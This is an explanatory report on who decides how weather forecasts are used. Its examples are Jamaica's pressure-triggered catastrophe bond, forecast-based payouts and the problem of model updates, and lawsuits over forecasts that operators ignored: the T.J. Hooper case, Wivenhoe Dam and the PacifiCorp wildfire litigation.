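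Florida also has its own public hurricane model, which *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* allows the state regulator to use when reviewing insurers' filings. The public model could be wrong too, but if it gives $960 for a house where a private model gives $1,192, the regulator knows where to start asking questions, without having to publish anyone's code.

Consumer groups fear that insurers will choose models with high loss estimates to justify higher prices. But a modeller quoted by The Decoder said that insurers generally buy the model with the lower loss estimate because it lets them do more business. The Financial Times adds that a model showing higher losses could require an insurer to hold more capital. An insurer could in principle use a high estimate to justify its prices and a low one to judge how much risk it can take on. California asks insurers to list on its form every model behind the catastrophe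 part of the price and the cost of reinsurance, which would reveal some of these differences. To find the rest, a regulator would have to compare the filing with the model the insurer uses to set its capital.

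## Jamaica's catastrophe bond: payment by a fixed trigger

Jamaica's government insures itself against hurricanes partly with parametric cover, which pays when a measurement crosses a value fixed in the contract, whatever the actual damage. An ordinary insurer sends people to value the damage, which can take months after a disaster, but with parametric cover somebody only has to look up the measurement. Jamaica's cover uses the air pressure at the centre of the storm, which is generally lower in stronger hurricanes.

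Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024 and did enough damage for the government to declare the whole country a disaster area, but the catastrophe bond paid nothing. The same bond paid its full $150 million after Hurricane Melissa crossed the island in October 2025.

### How the bond works

A catastrophe bond is a loan that the investors may not get back. The World Bank (2024) issued one for Jamaica, borrowing $150 million from investors until December 2027. Under a separate agreement, Jamaica pays the Bank a premium, and the Bank pays Jamaica whatever the investors lose. If no storm meets the bond's conditions in four hurricane seasons, the investors get all their money back.

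Investors also earn a margin of 7% a year on top of ordinary interest, according to *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*, an entry in the trade publication Artemis's directory of catastrophe bonds. That margin is $10.5 million, the same as Jamaica's annual payment. The modelling company AIR Worldwide estimated a 2.34% chance of a payout in the first year and an average annual loss to investors of 1.5% of the bond, or $2.25 million. Jamaica therefore pays more than four times the estimated average annual payout. It accepts this price because the money would arrive when the government needed it most.

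The contract divides Jamaica and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If the storm's centre passes through a box while its pressure is at or below that box's threshold, Jamaica receives at least 30% of the bond. The share rises in a straight line to 100% as the pressure falls. In an invented box that starts paying at 950 millibars (the same unit as hectopascals) and pays in full at 920, the share for a pressure P between those values is

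30% + 70% × (950 − P) / 30.

A storm at 935 millibars would bring Jamaica 65%, or $97.5 million. At 950 millibars it would bring $45 million, and at 951 nothing.

The position and pressure come from the "b-deck", a file that the US National Hurricane Center updates for each storm. Some older bonds relied on data that took weeks or months to become final, and revisions left investors unsure whether they had lost their money. Artemis explains that the b-deck is available very soon after a storm.

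AIR Worldwide is also the calculation agent, the company that compares the file with the grid and works out the payment. Under the prospectus for Jamaica's first bond, the World Bank's *Floating Rate Catastrophe-Linked Capital at Risk Notes due December 29, 2023* (2021), AIR uses the figures as reported and has no duty to check their accuracy. Its result is final unless someone notifies the Bank in writing of an obvious error within three business days of publication. The second bond renewed the first with a similar trigger.

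This trigger uses neither machine learning nor forecasts. The machine-learned forecasts of Melissa affected the warnings Jamaica received, but not the payment.

### Beryl and Melissa under the same rule

At 8 a.m. Miami time on 3 July 2024, Beryl was about 125 miles south-east of Kingston with a central pressure of 952 millibars, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Beryl Intermediate Advisory Number 19A* (2024). The hurricane was weakening, and its pressure had risen to 959 millibars by the time it brushed Jamaica's south coast. Later readings were 961 and 965 millibars.

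Artemis' early analysis, *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, found that Beryl had crossed two boxes, with thresholds of about 950 and 940 millibars, and that its pressure was too high in both. The neighbouring box had a threshold of 960, and Artemis called the result a very near miss because Beryl might have qualified if it had travelled slightly further north. Insurance Journal reported that Plenum, a Swiss firm that had invested in the bond, counted six boxes but also found that the pressure was too high in all of them.

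In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's said the storm missed the trigger by one or two millibars in one or two boxes. The pressure at closest approach suggests a wider gap, but both could be right if Beryl entered the first box soon after the morning reading of 952 millibars. Either way, a small change in the storm would have brought Jamaica a payout of at least $45 million.

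Melissa clearly met the trigger. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) estimated its pressure at landfall as 892 millibars, and the pressure was still about 921 when the storm left the north coast. AIR confirmed the full payout nine days after landfall, and the World Bank (2025) announced it on 7 November. Artemis's sources expected Jamaica to have the money by 1 December, about five weeks after the storm.

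| | Beryl, July 2024 | Melissa, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the centre | 45 miles south of Kingston, no landfall | Across western Jamaica |
| Central pressure | 959 mb near the coast | 892 mb at landfall, about 921 mb on leaving |
| Paid by the bond | Nothing | $150m |
| Paid by the regional insurance fund | About $26.6m | $91.9m |
| Damage in Jamaica | Serious on the south coast and to crops | About $8.8bn |

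The regional fund is the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), which sells parametric cover to governments. After Melissa it paid $70.8 million for the cyclone and $21.1 million for heavy rain, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025). The bond and the fund together covered less than 3% of the damage. They are meant to give the government cash in the first weeks, and most of the rebuilding must be financed in other ways.

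Even a trigger based on measurements depends on someone's estimate. According to The Weather Network's *305 km/h*, the Hurricane Center's final report put Melissa's landfall pressure at 897 millibars, five higher than the estimate on the day. Melissa was so strong that the difference didn't matter. But in the invented box above, a five-millibar difference would change the payout by $17.5 million on the sloping part of the scale, and near the threshold it could determine whether Jamaica gets anything. The contract therefore has to specify which version of the data counts as well as who supplies it.

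### Where the human decisions went

People made nearly every decision about Jamaica's bond when they wrote the contract in the spring of 2024, whereas PG&E's Officer-in-Charge and the Captain of the Port can change their minds until the last hour.

1. Choose the model. The World Bank hired AIR, whose catastrophe model estimated the risk for investors. The payment itself relies on the Hurricane Center's data, which the contract names.
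2. Set the threshold. Jamaica and the World Bank agreed the grid and its pressures, at a price that investors would accept.
3. Order the action. AIR's calculation obliges the Bank to pay.
4. Override the result. Nobody can. Jamaica couldn't ask for money after Beryl because the damage was severe, and investors couldn't have withheld it after Melissa had the damage been slight.
5. Review the decision. Under the 2021 terms, anyone disputing the result has three business days to point out an obvious error. No one reviews whether the method was a good one.

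The bond is possible because no one has the right to override the trigger. Investors in Zurich or Bermuda can't judge damage in Jamaica, and they would demand a higher return if the government could argue for a payout after a disaster. Jamaica also benefits, because nobody can delay the money by disputing a repair bill. But a badly set threshold stays in force until the contract ends or the parties renegotiate it.

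Hurricane Center staff still use judgement when they estimate a storm's pressure, particularly if no aircraft has measured it and they must work from satellite images. They are a suitable source because they aren't parties to the bond and gain nothing whether or not it pays. If they came to rely on a machine-learned method for reading those images, the measured trigger would depend partly on machine learning without any change to the contract.

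### Damage without payment

Basis risk is the insurers' term for a mismatch between payout and damage. It can favour the insured, since a very deep storm could cross an empty part of the grid and trigger a payout despite doing little damage. In Beryl's case, the mismatch hurt the insured. Central pressure doesn't indicate how far the strong winds extend, how much rain falls or whether crops are ready for harvest.

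The strongest criticism came from the V20, a group of countries highly exposed to climate change. In *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible CAT Bond Trigger Conditions*, Ahmed and Rambarran (2024) argued that the rigid trigger protected investors and left Jamaica vulnerable. They noted that Jamaica's first bond had also paid nothing after Grace in 2021 and Ian in 2022, and that small boxes can miss a storm that causes widespread damage. They proposed combining the pressure readings with "soft" triggers that rely on judgement, such as a declared state of emergency. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, added in *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) that a bond must be profitable enough to attract investors, which makes it expensive for poor countries.

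The World Bank replied that the bond had worked as designed. "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print," Michael Bennett of its treasury told Fortune. His colleague George Richardson said that a bond that paid more often would cost more. Two days after the storm, Jamaica's finance minister, Nigel Clarke, took a similar view in his ministry's *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* (2024). He said the bond was meant for a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall, and that the government had never expected every storm to trigger every source of money. After Beryl, the government could draw on two reserve funds with 4.5 billion Jamaican dollars (roughly US$29 million), and it began arranging to borrow under a credit line from the Inter-American Development Bank.

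In Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*, Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection, a London organisation that advises on disaster finance, also judged that these sources gave Jamaica enough money. His judgment answers the charge that the bond's failure to pay left the country short of money, but it doesn't show that the grid was in the right place or that $10.5 million a year was a fair price for the bond.

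The V20 proposal for soft triggers cites a World Bank credit line that already uses them. A government must repay what it draws from a credit line, so it has little reason to declare an emergency needlessly. A bond with a soft trigger would lack that safeguard, because the government would receive the investors' capital and not have to repay it. Raising the pressure thresholds so that weaker storms could meet them would reduce the risk of another non-payment like the one after Beryl, without giving either side control over the payment.

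In May 2026 the World Bank (2026) issued $200 million of new cover, again for four years, to replace the bond that Melissa used up.

| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $150m | $200m |
| Estimated chance of a payout in a year | 2.34% | 3.86% |
| Chance of at least one payout in four years | 9% | 15% |
| Average payout per year | $2.25m | $4.96m |
| Investors' margin per year | 7%, or $10.5m | 6.75%, or $13.5m |

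The four-year figures assume that the risk is the same each year. Investors accepted a lower margin for a bond that looks riskier than the previous one, on which they had just lost everything, although the two risk estimates come from different models. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) records that the Bank used Moody's RMS for the first time, as both risk modeller and calculation agent. Some of the rise from 2.34% to 3.86% may therefore reflect the new model rather than more generous thresholds. Separating the two effects would require running one company's model on both grids.

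### Paying on a forecast

A trigger based on measured weather releases money after the storm, when it can pay for repairs but can't prevent harm. If the trigger uses a forecast instead, the money can arrive early enough for people to move their animals or buy food. But this adds another kind of error, since the money may be paid for a disaster that never comes, or not paid because the forecast missed one.

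The United Nations tried this in Bangladesh in July 2020, when its emergency fund released $5.2 million before a flood on the Jamuna river. The scheme had two triggers. The first was met if a global flood model gave a more than 50% chance, about ten days ahead, of a one-in-five-year flood, and aid agencies then prepared. The second was met if Bangladesh's own flood centre forecast, up to five days ahead, that the river would rise 85 centimetres above its official danger level. Both forecasts came from physics-based models.

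If the forecast is well calibrated, a 50% threshold produces at most about one false alarm for every correct warning. The cost–loss rule would set a lower threshold for actions that are cheap relative to the loss they could prevent, and a higher one for expensive actions. The agencies split the decision in two, which let them do the cheap part on the first, less certain forecast and wait for the second before handing out cash.

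Both triggers were met, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compares recipients with similar households that the programme had not reached. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better, had lost fewer possessions and had borrowed less at high cost. The households were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may have other causes. The study mainly compares cash with no cash. To measure what the forecast added, researchers would need a group that received the same sum after the flood.

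### When the model changes during the contract

AIR estimated the risk of Jamaica's first bond with version 10.1 of its Caribbean cyclone model, and the prospectus warned that later versions might give materially different results. A new version would have changed what investors thought the bond was worth, but not what Jamaica received for a given storm. If a contract pays on a forecast, however, a new version of the forecasting model can change the payment.

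Machine-learned models change quickly. ECMWF put the second version of its machine-learned ensemble into service less than eleven months after the first. At that rate, a four-year contract could outlast several versions.

Suppose a contract pays $10 million in any season when the forecast chance of a severe flood reaches 50%. When the parties test the old version of the forecasting model on 40 past seasons, the forecast reaches 50% in four of them, so the average payment is $1 million a year. With the new version, it reaches 50% in six, which raises the average to $1.5 million. The insurer's expected payments rise by half for the same premium, even though the flood risk hasn't changed.

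The parties could freeze the old version of the model, but its forecasts could still change because the forecasting centre goes on changing the analysis that the model starts from. In ECMWF's tests, one such change increased the first version's temperature errors. A frozen model also gets no repairs, and somebody has to be paid to keep running it.

Alternatively, they could raise the threshold, perhaps to 58%, so that the new version again pays in four of the 40 seasons. This protects the insurer's price. But if the two extra seasons had real floods that the old version missed, the higher threshold would take away the benefit of the better forecast. The contract has to settle in advance whether an update should preserve the frequency of payment or the stated probability at which people receive help, because once the update arrives, each side will know which answer favours it.

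Testing the new version on past seasons is quick because machine-learned models run fast, but the results can mislead. If the model was trained on those seasons, it will probably forecast them better than it forecasts the next season. ECMWF trained its ensemble on data up to 2023, which leaves very few later seasons for a fair test of how well it forecasts a flood that comes once in five years.

A contract that pays on a machine-learned forecast therefore needs to fix at least the following:

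- the model, its version and the source of its starting analysis
- the place, the quantity, the hour of the forecast run and the method of turning ensemble members into a probability, including any local correction
- a stored copy of each forecast, which both sides can inspect
- a substitute if the forecast arrives late or the supplier withdraws the model
- how much notice the supplier gives of an update, and how long the old and new versions run side by side
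- who recalculates the threshold, on which years, and by what date before the season starts

Recalculating a threshold takes more judgement than reading a pressure from a file, as AIR does. Whoever recalculates it should have no stake in the payment and finish before the next flood appears in the forecast.

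## Three court cases about forecasts that were not acted on

None of these three cases involved machine learning. Weather Bureau staff made the forecast in the first case in 1928, before computer models existed, and the forecasts in the other two, in 2011 and 2020, almost certainly relied on physics-based models. In each case an operator had a forecast of dangerous weather, or could have had one at little cost, and people who suffered losses argued that the operator should have acted on it. The courts had to decide what to expect of a careful operator. They will face the same problem when an operator disregards a machine-learned forecast.

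### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three coal barges. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on the 8th in fair weather. A gale was blowing before noon the next day. The last barge in each tow eventually sank off New Jersey, after its crew got off safely.

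According to the appeal court's opinion, which Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* reproduces, the weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten every morning and evening. The morning forecast on the 8th was for moderate winds, increasing on Friday, the 9th. The master of another northbound tow heard the gist of it around noon, saw that his barometer had fallen slightly, and put in at the Breakwater. Three more tows followed him. The evening forecast was worse, with east and southeast winds becoming "fresh to strong". The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither broadcast because their radios didn't work. The radios belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them.

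The owners of the coal sued the barges, the barges' owner sued the tugs, and the tugs' owner asked the court to limit its liability. The trial judge found all four vessels unseaworthy, or unfit for the voyage. The barges leaked and their pumps failed, and the tugs lacked radios that could have received a warning to shelter. He held each tug and its barge jointly liable to the owner of the cargo, and each tug liable for half the loss of its barge. In July 1932 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the decision.

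Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, did not fault the masters for continuing after the storm broke. Turning back would have meant facing the seas with three barges in tow, and he would not overrule a master's choice in such conditions unless it was plainly wrong. He was much stricter about the radios, which the owner had time to provide before the voyage.

### Why common practice was no defence

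The tugs' owner could point out that only one coastal towing line supplied radios, while the others relied on whatever sets their crews brought aboard. Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so a company can't excuse carelessness by showing that the rest of its industry is equally careless. Industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but the court sets the legal standard.

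He did not need to go that far. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so the owner had no settled custom to rely on. It was enough to say that the companies that had thought radios necessary were right. The case is famous for the broader statement, but its facts support the narrower rule that an operator can't excuse itself by pointing to slow competitors when others have already adopted a cheap and useful precaution.

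American courts still cite the case in disputes well outside shipping. In *Stagl v. Delta Air Lines* (1997), the same appeals court quoted the principle that courts may hold a company to a higher standard than its industry's if the industry lags behind what prudence requires. Another federal appeals court, in *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996), read the opinion to mean that judges need good reason to find that a whole trade has fallen behind.

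Hand later wrote his idea of negligence as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another case about a barge, he said that an owner's liability depends on whether

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the injury. This is almost exactly the cost–loss rule, except that L must include harm to other people.

### Does an operator have to use a better forecast?

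Hand gave several reasons for requiring a radio. A suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. Tugs pulling half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre, so they needed early warning, which they could get only by radio. The masters' evidence also suggested that a warning would have changed what they did. The master of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have put in if he had received a report like the evening one.

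An operator that declines a machine-learned forecast but already receives official ones is in a stronger position than the tugs' owner, because it has another source of warning. A radio would also have given the tugs the same forecast everyone else was using, whereas a new model may disagree with the official forecast and sometimes be wrong when the official one is right. For wind, the evidence on machine-learned ensembles is still mixed, as the tests by Van Velthoven and colleagues showed. A court would struggle to find that every prudent port needed such a forecast to decide when to stop its cranes.

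That could change for a particular use, and the formula shows what a court would need to know. In an invented example, damaging gusts hit a container terminal once every two years, and a storm that the forecast misses does $4m of damage to other people's ships. The terminal's present forecast catches 80% of these storms and a new one would catch 85%. The new forecast would therefore prevent an average of

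0.5 × 0.05 × $4m = $100,000

of damage a year. If it costs $30,000 and causes no additional false alarms, the terminal should buy it. But if it also causes two more unnecessary stoppages a year, each costing $50,000, the burden rises to $130,000 and the terminal can reasonably refuse. A vendor that advertises only the share of storms its model catches has left out half of the comparison.

The injured party would also have to show that the better forecast would have led the operator to act. In 1932 the court could rely on the other four tows and on the masters' testimony. With a probability forecast, the injured party would have to show that the probability would have passed the threshold at which a prudent operator acts. A lawyer might try to prove this by running the model again on the weather before the accident. If the model has since been trained on data that includes the accident, the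 rerun would make it look more accurate than it was, so the court would need the version on sale at the time.

The *Hooper* case applies more directly to an operator that has a forecast service but neglects it. The tugs had radios, but nobody at the company made sure they worked. A utility that doesn't notice its forecast feed has failed overnight and a port that leaves its staff to consult free weather apps on their own phones are in much the same position.

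The decision does not require the forecast to be accurate, either. The evening broadcast hardly suggested the gale that followed, which blew at 40 to 50 mph for at least five hours and reached 56 mph. Hand still thought the broadcast would have sent prudent masters into shelter, because four of their colleagues had gone in after the milder morning forecast. A forecaster's underestimate will therefore not always excuse an operator that had reason to act on the forecast it was given.

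### What the dam engineers at Wivenhoe had to forecast

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, stores drinking water for the city and protects it from floods. Its operators normally keep the upper part of the reservoir empty to catch floodwater, which they then release through gates. Opening the gates early floods low bridges downstream, perhaps unnecessarily, but waiting may force the operators to release far more water when the river below the dam is already high.

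A hypothetical dam shows why the rainfall forecast matters. It has room for 1,000 million cubic metres of floodwater. Rain that has already fallen will bring 600 million, which fits, but forecast rain would raise the total to 1,300 million, so the operators would have to release 300 million. Over two days, they would have to release an average of about 1,700 cubic metres a second. If they waited until only 12 hours remained, the average would rise to about 6,900.

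The operating manual in force at Wivenhoe in January 2011 set priorities according to the lake's level. Below 68.5 metres, the engineers were mainly to avoid disrupting rural life downstream, which meant keeping bridges open. Between 68.5 and 74 metres, the priority was protecting urban areas, and above 74 metres it was the safety of the dam. The manual required the engineers to choose a strategy using both the actual level and predictions of the level and the river's flow, based on the best available forecasts of rainfall and streamflow.

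Four flood engineers ran the dam in shifts as heavy rain fell in early January. They received rainfall forecasts from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology and could run their flood model with or without the forecast rain. They based releases mainly on "rain on the ground", the rain that gauges had already recorded, because they doubted that the forecasts were accurate enough to justify flooding people downstream. The rain continued, the lake rose above 74 metres, and on 11 January they increased the release to about 7,500 cubic metres a second. The Brisbane River peaked in the city two days later.

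### Why Seqwater won on appeal

A company whose shop had flooded led a class action for thousands of property owners. It sued in New South Wales because Queensland had no suitable class action procedure when the case began. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales found three defendants liable for negligence in November 2019: Seqwater, which owned the dam; SunWater, which Seqwater had engaged to help manage floods; and the State of Queensland.

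Seqwater, SunWater and the State had each employed at least one of the four engineers, so each was responsible for its engineers' negligence. Justice Beech-Jones held that the manual required the engineers to take forecast rain into account when they chose a strategy, and that they had not done so properly. He found that competent engineers would have released more water earlier, when the river below the dam had room for it. He later assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the State.

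Seqwater and SunWater appealed, but SunWater and the State then agreed to settle for A$440 million. According to Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that ran the class action, another judge approved the settlement on 4 May 2021, which left Seqwater as the only appellant. Shortly before the hearing, Seqwater gave up its argument that it owed the property owners no duty of care, so the appeal was about how careful it had to be.

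On 8 September 2021 the New South Wales Court of Appeal ruled for Seqwater. Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021) explains that the outcome depended on which of two sections of Queensland's Civil Liability Act applied. Section 9 requires reasonable care. Section 36 sets a lower standard for public authorities, under which an authority is liable for exercising its functions wrongly only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with the same functions could properly have considered it reasonable. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* notes that the trial judge had found that section 36 did not apply.

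The Court of Appeal decided that section 36 did apply, and that the engineers' conduct did not fall below its standard. The property owners therefore had to show that no dam authority could properly have thought the engineers' approach reasonable, and it was not enough that many engineers might have relied more on the forecasts.

Under the ruling, a public authority in Queensland can make a questionable decision about a forecast without having to pay for the resulting damage. A private utility or terminal operator that doesn't exercise public functions would not normally have this protection, even if it made the same kind of mistake with the same forecast. The ruling doesn't mean that the engineers were right to give so little weight to forecast rain, or that operators may disregard their manuals.

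The timing of the settlement also mattered a great deal. All three defendants faced claims over the same flood and the same four engineers. Two of them settled for A$440 million, while the third, which had the largest share of the liability, refused to settle and paid the property owners nothing. Who paid depended more on the legal protection of public bodies and the defendants' willingness to risk an appeal than on their share in the decisions at the dam.

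### How Lake Mendocino rewrote its rules

The Wivenhoe engineers had to consider forecasts, but they had little guidance on how much rain, at what probability, justified flooding a bridge. Operators can settle such questions in advance, as they did at Lake Mendocino, a much smaller reservoir in northern California.

The US Army Corps of Engineers owns the dam and controls releases for flood protection. Sonoma Water, the regional supplier, controls releases when the lake is low enough to be used only for water supply. Under the old rules, the Corps had to keep the lake at or below 68,400 acre-feet in midwinter (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). If a storm raised the lake above that limit, the Corps released the excess, even when the forecast was dry. It did so after a storm in December 2012, and a severe drought followed.

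Researchers, Sonoma Water and the Corps then developed a method called forecast-informed reservoir operations. Statistically corrected forecasts from physics-based weather models go into a river model, which produces an ensemble of possible inflows for the next 15 days. A decision tool calculates the chance that the lake will rise too high and recommends releasing water if that chance exceeds a fixed limit. The method does not require a machine-learned weather model, although one could supply the rainfall forecasts.

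Even when the forecast was dry, staff needed approval to exceed the old limit. For the trial, Sonoma Water requested a temporary change, called a deviation, and the Corps' regional headquarters approved it. The change let the Corps keep up to 11,650 acre-feet above the winter limit if it could release the water safely before the next large storm. The Corps' water managers still decided each release, and could let out more than the tool recommended. The Corps has since included forecasts in the dam's permanent operating rules.

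In the dry winter of 2019–20, the method saved more than 11,000 acre-feet of water, leaving the lake about a fifth fuller than it would have been under the old rules. That single season tested the decision to keep water during a drought, and it provides less evidence of how the method would perform in an extreme flood. But the cap on additional water limits the harm a bad forecast can do, because most of the flood space stays empty whatever the forecast.

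The engineers at Wivenhoe would have had to trust a forecast of heavy rain enough to flood bridges, while the operators at Lake Mendocino need to trust a forecast of dry weather enough to keep water they would otherwise have released. A wrong forecast has different consequences in each case, so the rules from one dam would not suit the other. Other operators can copy the procedure, which is to test the forecasts on past storms, set the acceptable risk, and record who may depart from the rule before anyone has to use it.

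### PacifiCorp and the Oregon windstorm

Over Labor Day weekend in September 2020, fires in Oregon killed 11 people and destroyed thousands of homes. The utility PacifiCorp had left its power lines on despite a forecast of hurricane-force winds, according to KLCC's *PacifiCorp wins victory in Oregon wildfire lawsuit* (2026).

State officials had asked PacifiCorp to reconsider. OPB (2023), the state's public broadcaster, reported that the governor's chief of staff, Nik Blosser, arranged a call with several utilities on the evening of 7 September, hours before the worst of the wind. On the call, Doug Grafe, the state's chief of fire protection, urged them to switch off lines. The reporter Zach Urness wrote that the call began at 8 p.m. and lasted about 15 minutes, and that Grafe could try to persuade the utilities but could not order them to act. Portland General Electric and Consumers Power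 cut power in some areas that night, but PacifiCorp did not.

The right to cut power thus belonged to PacifiCorp, as it does to utilities in California. The officials who knew most about the fire danger could only advise. At the 2023 trial, the company did not dispute that it had chosen to keep its lines on throughout the fires, according to OPB's *As 2020 wildfire trial defense begins, PacifiCorp offers competing experts to jury* (2023).

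PacifiCorp defended its decision not to shut off power. In opening arguments, its lawyer called widespread shutoffs a "sledgehammer" and said that Oregon's utility regulator advised using them only as a last resort (OPB, 2023). The company also argued that electricity helped emergency crews and people trying to escape, and that senior staff had asked for continuous weather updates to judge whether a shutoff was necessary. According to LexisNexis' trial summary, *James et al. v. PacifiCorp et al*, the company said the shutoffs the plaintiffs had in mind would have cut power to hospitals.

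These arguments were serious, because a shutoff during an evacuation can prevent fires but also stop water pumps and phone masts. They would have been more convincing if PacifiCorp had been able to show how it weighed these dangers at the time. Salvatore (2023), in *PacifiCorp Exec Can't Name Wildfire Responses In Testimony*, reported that the chief executive of Pacific Power, the PacifiCorp division that serves Oregon, could not name any company policy that staff had used that day. Salvatore's *Blaze Intel Didn't Demand Shutoffs, PacifiCorp Jury Told* (2023) reported that another executive, who had helped run the emergency centre, rejected the claim that the company should have cut the power.

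### What the jury found

In *James v. PacifiCorp* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals lists ten failures that the plaintiffs alleged against PacifiCorp at each of four fires. Several concerned trees and equipment. The plaintiffs also alleged that the company left its power lines on, both before the fires and after it knew that lines had fallen, and that it did not change its operations despite warnings about the weather.

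One of the ten allegations was about the quality of the forecast itself. PacifiCorp had marked out limited zones in which it would consider a shutoff. The plaintiffs said that it had failed to obtain detailed weather information for deciding whether to cut power outside those zones. If they were right, the company had limited its use of forecasts to the zones, and a better weather model would have made no difference to customers outside them. Of the ten allegations, this one most resembles the *Hooper* case, because it concerns information the operator could have had.

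In June 2023 the jury found PacifiCorp liable for negligence, gross negligence, public and private nuisance, and trespass. It awarded the 17 named plaintiffs about $89 million, including $17 million in punitive damages. It also found the company liable to a class that included the owners of more than 2,000 properties, whose damages later juries would set. The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a power company pay for wildfire damage?* noted at the time that the total could reach billions.

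For each claim and each fire, jurors decided whether PacifiCorp's conduct was wrongful and whether it harmed the named plaintiffs and the entire class. According to the Court of Appeals' description of the verdict form, they did not have to say which of the ten failures they accepted, and some may have thought the untrimmed trees were enough. News reports, including AP (2026), often describe the verdict more specifically, as a finding that PacifiCorp negligently failed to cut power despite warnings. The verdict supports the view that a utility can be liable for keeping its lines on in forecast high winds, but it doesn't establish at what wind speed or probability the utility must switch them off.

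### Why the verdict is in doubt

On 8 April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed the verdict because the judge had instructed jurors that they could "assume that the evidence at the trial applies to all class members". The court held that this instruction was wrong because the four fires had started in different ways and some were more than 100 miles apart.

The problem was worst in the Santiam Canyon, the site of the largest fire. For the other three fires, the plaintiffs argued that a particular fault on PacifiCorp's lines had started the fire that burned each property. In the canyon, they attributed a dozen or more fires to the company, but lightning had already started another, the Beachie Creek Fire, which later burned through the same area. The plaintiffs argued that PacifiCorp was also responsible for the damage from the lightning fire, because fires from its lines had driven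 out the firefighters who might have stopped it. PacifiCorp replied that embers from the lightning fire had caused many of the smaller fires, and that the lightning fire had arrived earlier than the plaintiffs claimed.

A homeowner on one side of the canyon could therefore have a much stronger case than one several miles away. Just before closing arguments, the plaintiffs themselves tried to remove what looks like more than half of the canyon from the case to match the evidence, but the trial judge refused.

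The decision did not clear PacifiCorp of negligence. The court rejected the company's argument that the trial judge should have ruled in its favour for lack of evidence that its fires had harmed everyone in the class. The court did not decide whether the judge should have allowed a single class, or whether the plaintiffs could claim for distress and other non-financial harm. PacifiCorp has said that a state forestry report "completely exonerated" it, according to OPB's *PacifiCorp appeals class action ruling over 2020 Oregon wildfires* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the trial, where the company accepted that its equipment had started the fire at the Gates School in the canyon and that a tree touching its lines had caused another of the four fires. But it disputed how much of the damage those fires had done and whether it had been negligent.

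In the opinion's most important passage for weather forecasts, the court briefly gave the missing detailed weather data as an example of evidence that might fairly apply to everyone in the class. A company makes one decision about what forecasts to buy, which affects all its customers. A new jury could perhaps consider that decision once for all the plaintiffs, but would still have to decide which homes burned because of it.

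The Oregon Supreme Court agreed in June to hear the case quickly. Jefferson Public Radio's *Dispute over $2.2 billion to thousands of wildfire survivors* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs had also asked the Court of Appeals to remove Judge Anna Joyce, who wrote the April opinion, from the case. She had represented PacifiCorp before she became a judge and had not disclosed this. Joyce replied that the work was unrelated and that she had no financial interest in the outcome.

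Survivors filled the courtroom for the hearing in November, according to OPB's *Wildfire survivors pack courtroom for PacifiCorp lawsuit* (2026). On 20 November the Oregon Supreme Court widened its review to every error that PacifiCorp had raised on appeal, including the decision to allow a class action, and set deadlines in early 2027 for written arguments. Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026) reported that PacifiCorp will face no more trials to set damages until the appeal ends.

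The amount at stake is unclear. Claims Journal reports that the April decision overturned $1.25 billion in awards to 201 plaintiffs, or about $6.2 million each. Jefferson Public Radio gives a figure of more than $2.2 billion for about 2,000 people, or about $1.1 million each. The two outlets must be counting different groups. If the plaintiffs eventually win, the company could owe tens of billions.

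PacifiCorp has separately agreed to pay more than $2 billion to settle other claims over the 2020 fires, including $575 million to the federal government, according to AP. It has also had to post bonds with the court while it appeals. In February 2026, short of cash, it announced that it would sell power plants and distribution lines in Washington state for $1.9 billion to Portland General Electric, one of the two utilities that cut power on the night of the storm.

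### Who held the decision rights

| | T.J. Hooper, 1928 | Wivenhoe, 2011 | PacifiCorp, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned part of the forecast | None | None known | None known |
| Choose the model | The weather bureau made the forecast. The tugs' owner decided whether to supply a radio | The Bureau of Meteorology forecast the rain. The engineers chose whether to include it in their flood model | PacifiCorp chose its weather information |
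| Set the threshold | Each master, with no written rule | The manual set lake levels, but no probability of rain | PacifiCorp, which also drew the shutoff zones |
| Order the action | The master | The flood engineers | PacifiCorp. State officials could only advise |
| Override the forecast | The master | The senior flood engineer, who was to consult Seqwater and the state before departing from the manual | PacifiCorp |
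| Review the decision | Federal courts | A public inquiry, then the courts | A jury, then Oregon's appeal courts |

In all three cases, the people who could order the action could also decide how much to rely on the forecast. Farmers and shopkeepers below the dam and homeowners in the Santiam Canyon had no say in either decision. They could only sue afterwards, which took more than ten years in Queensland and has already taken six in Oregon.

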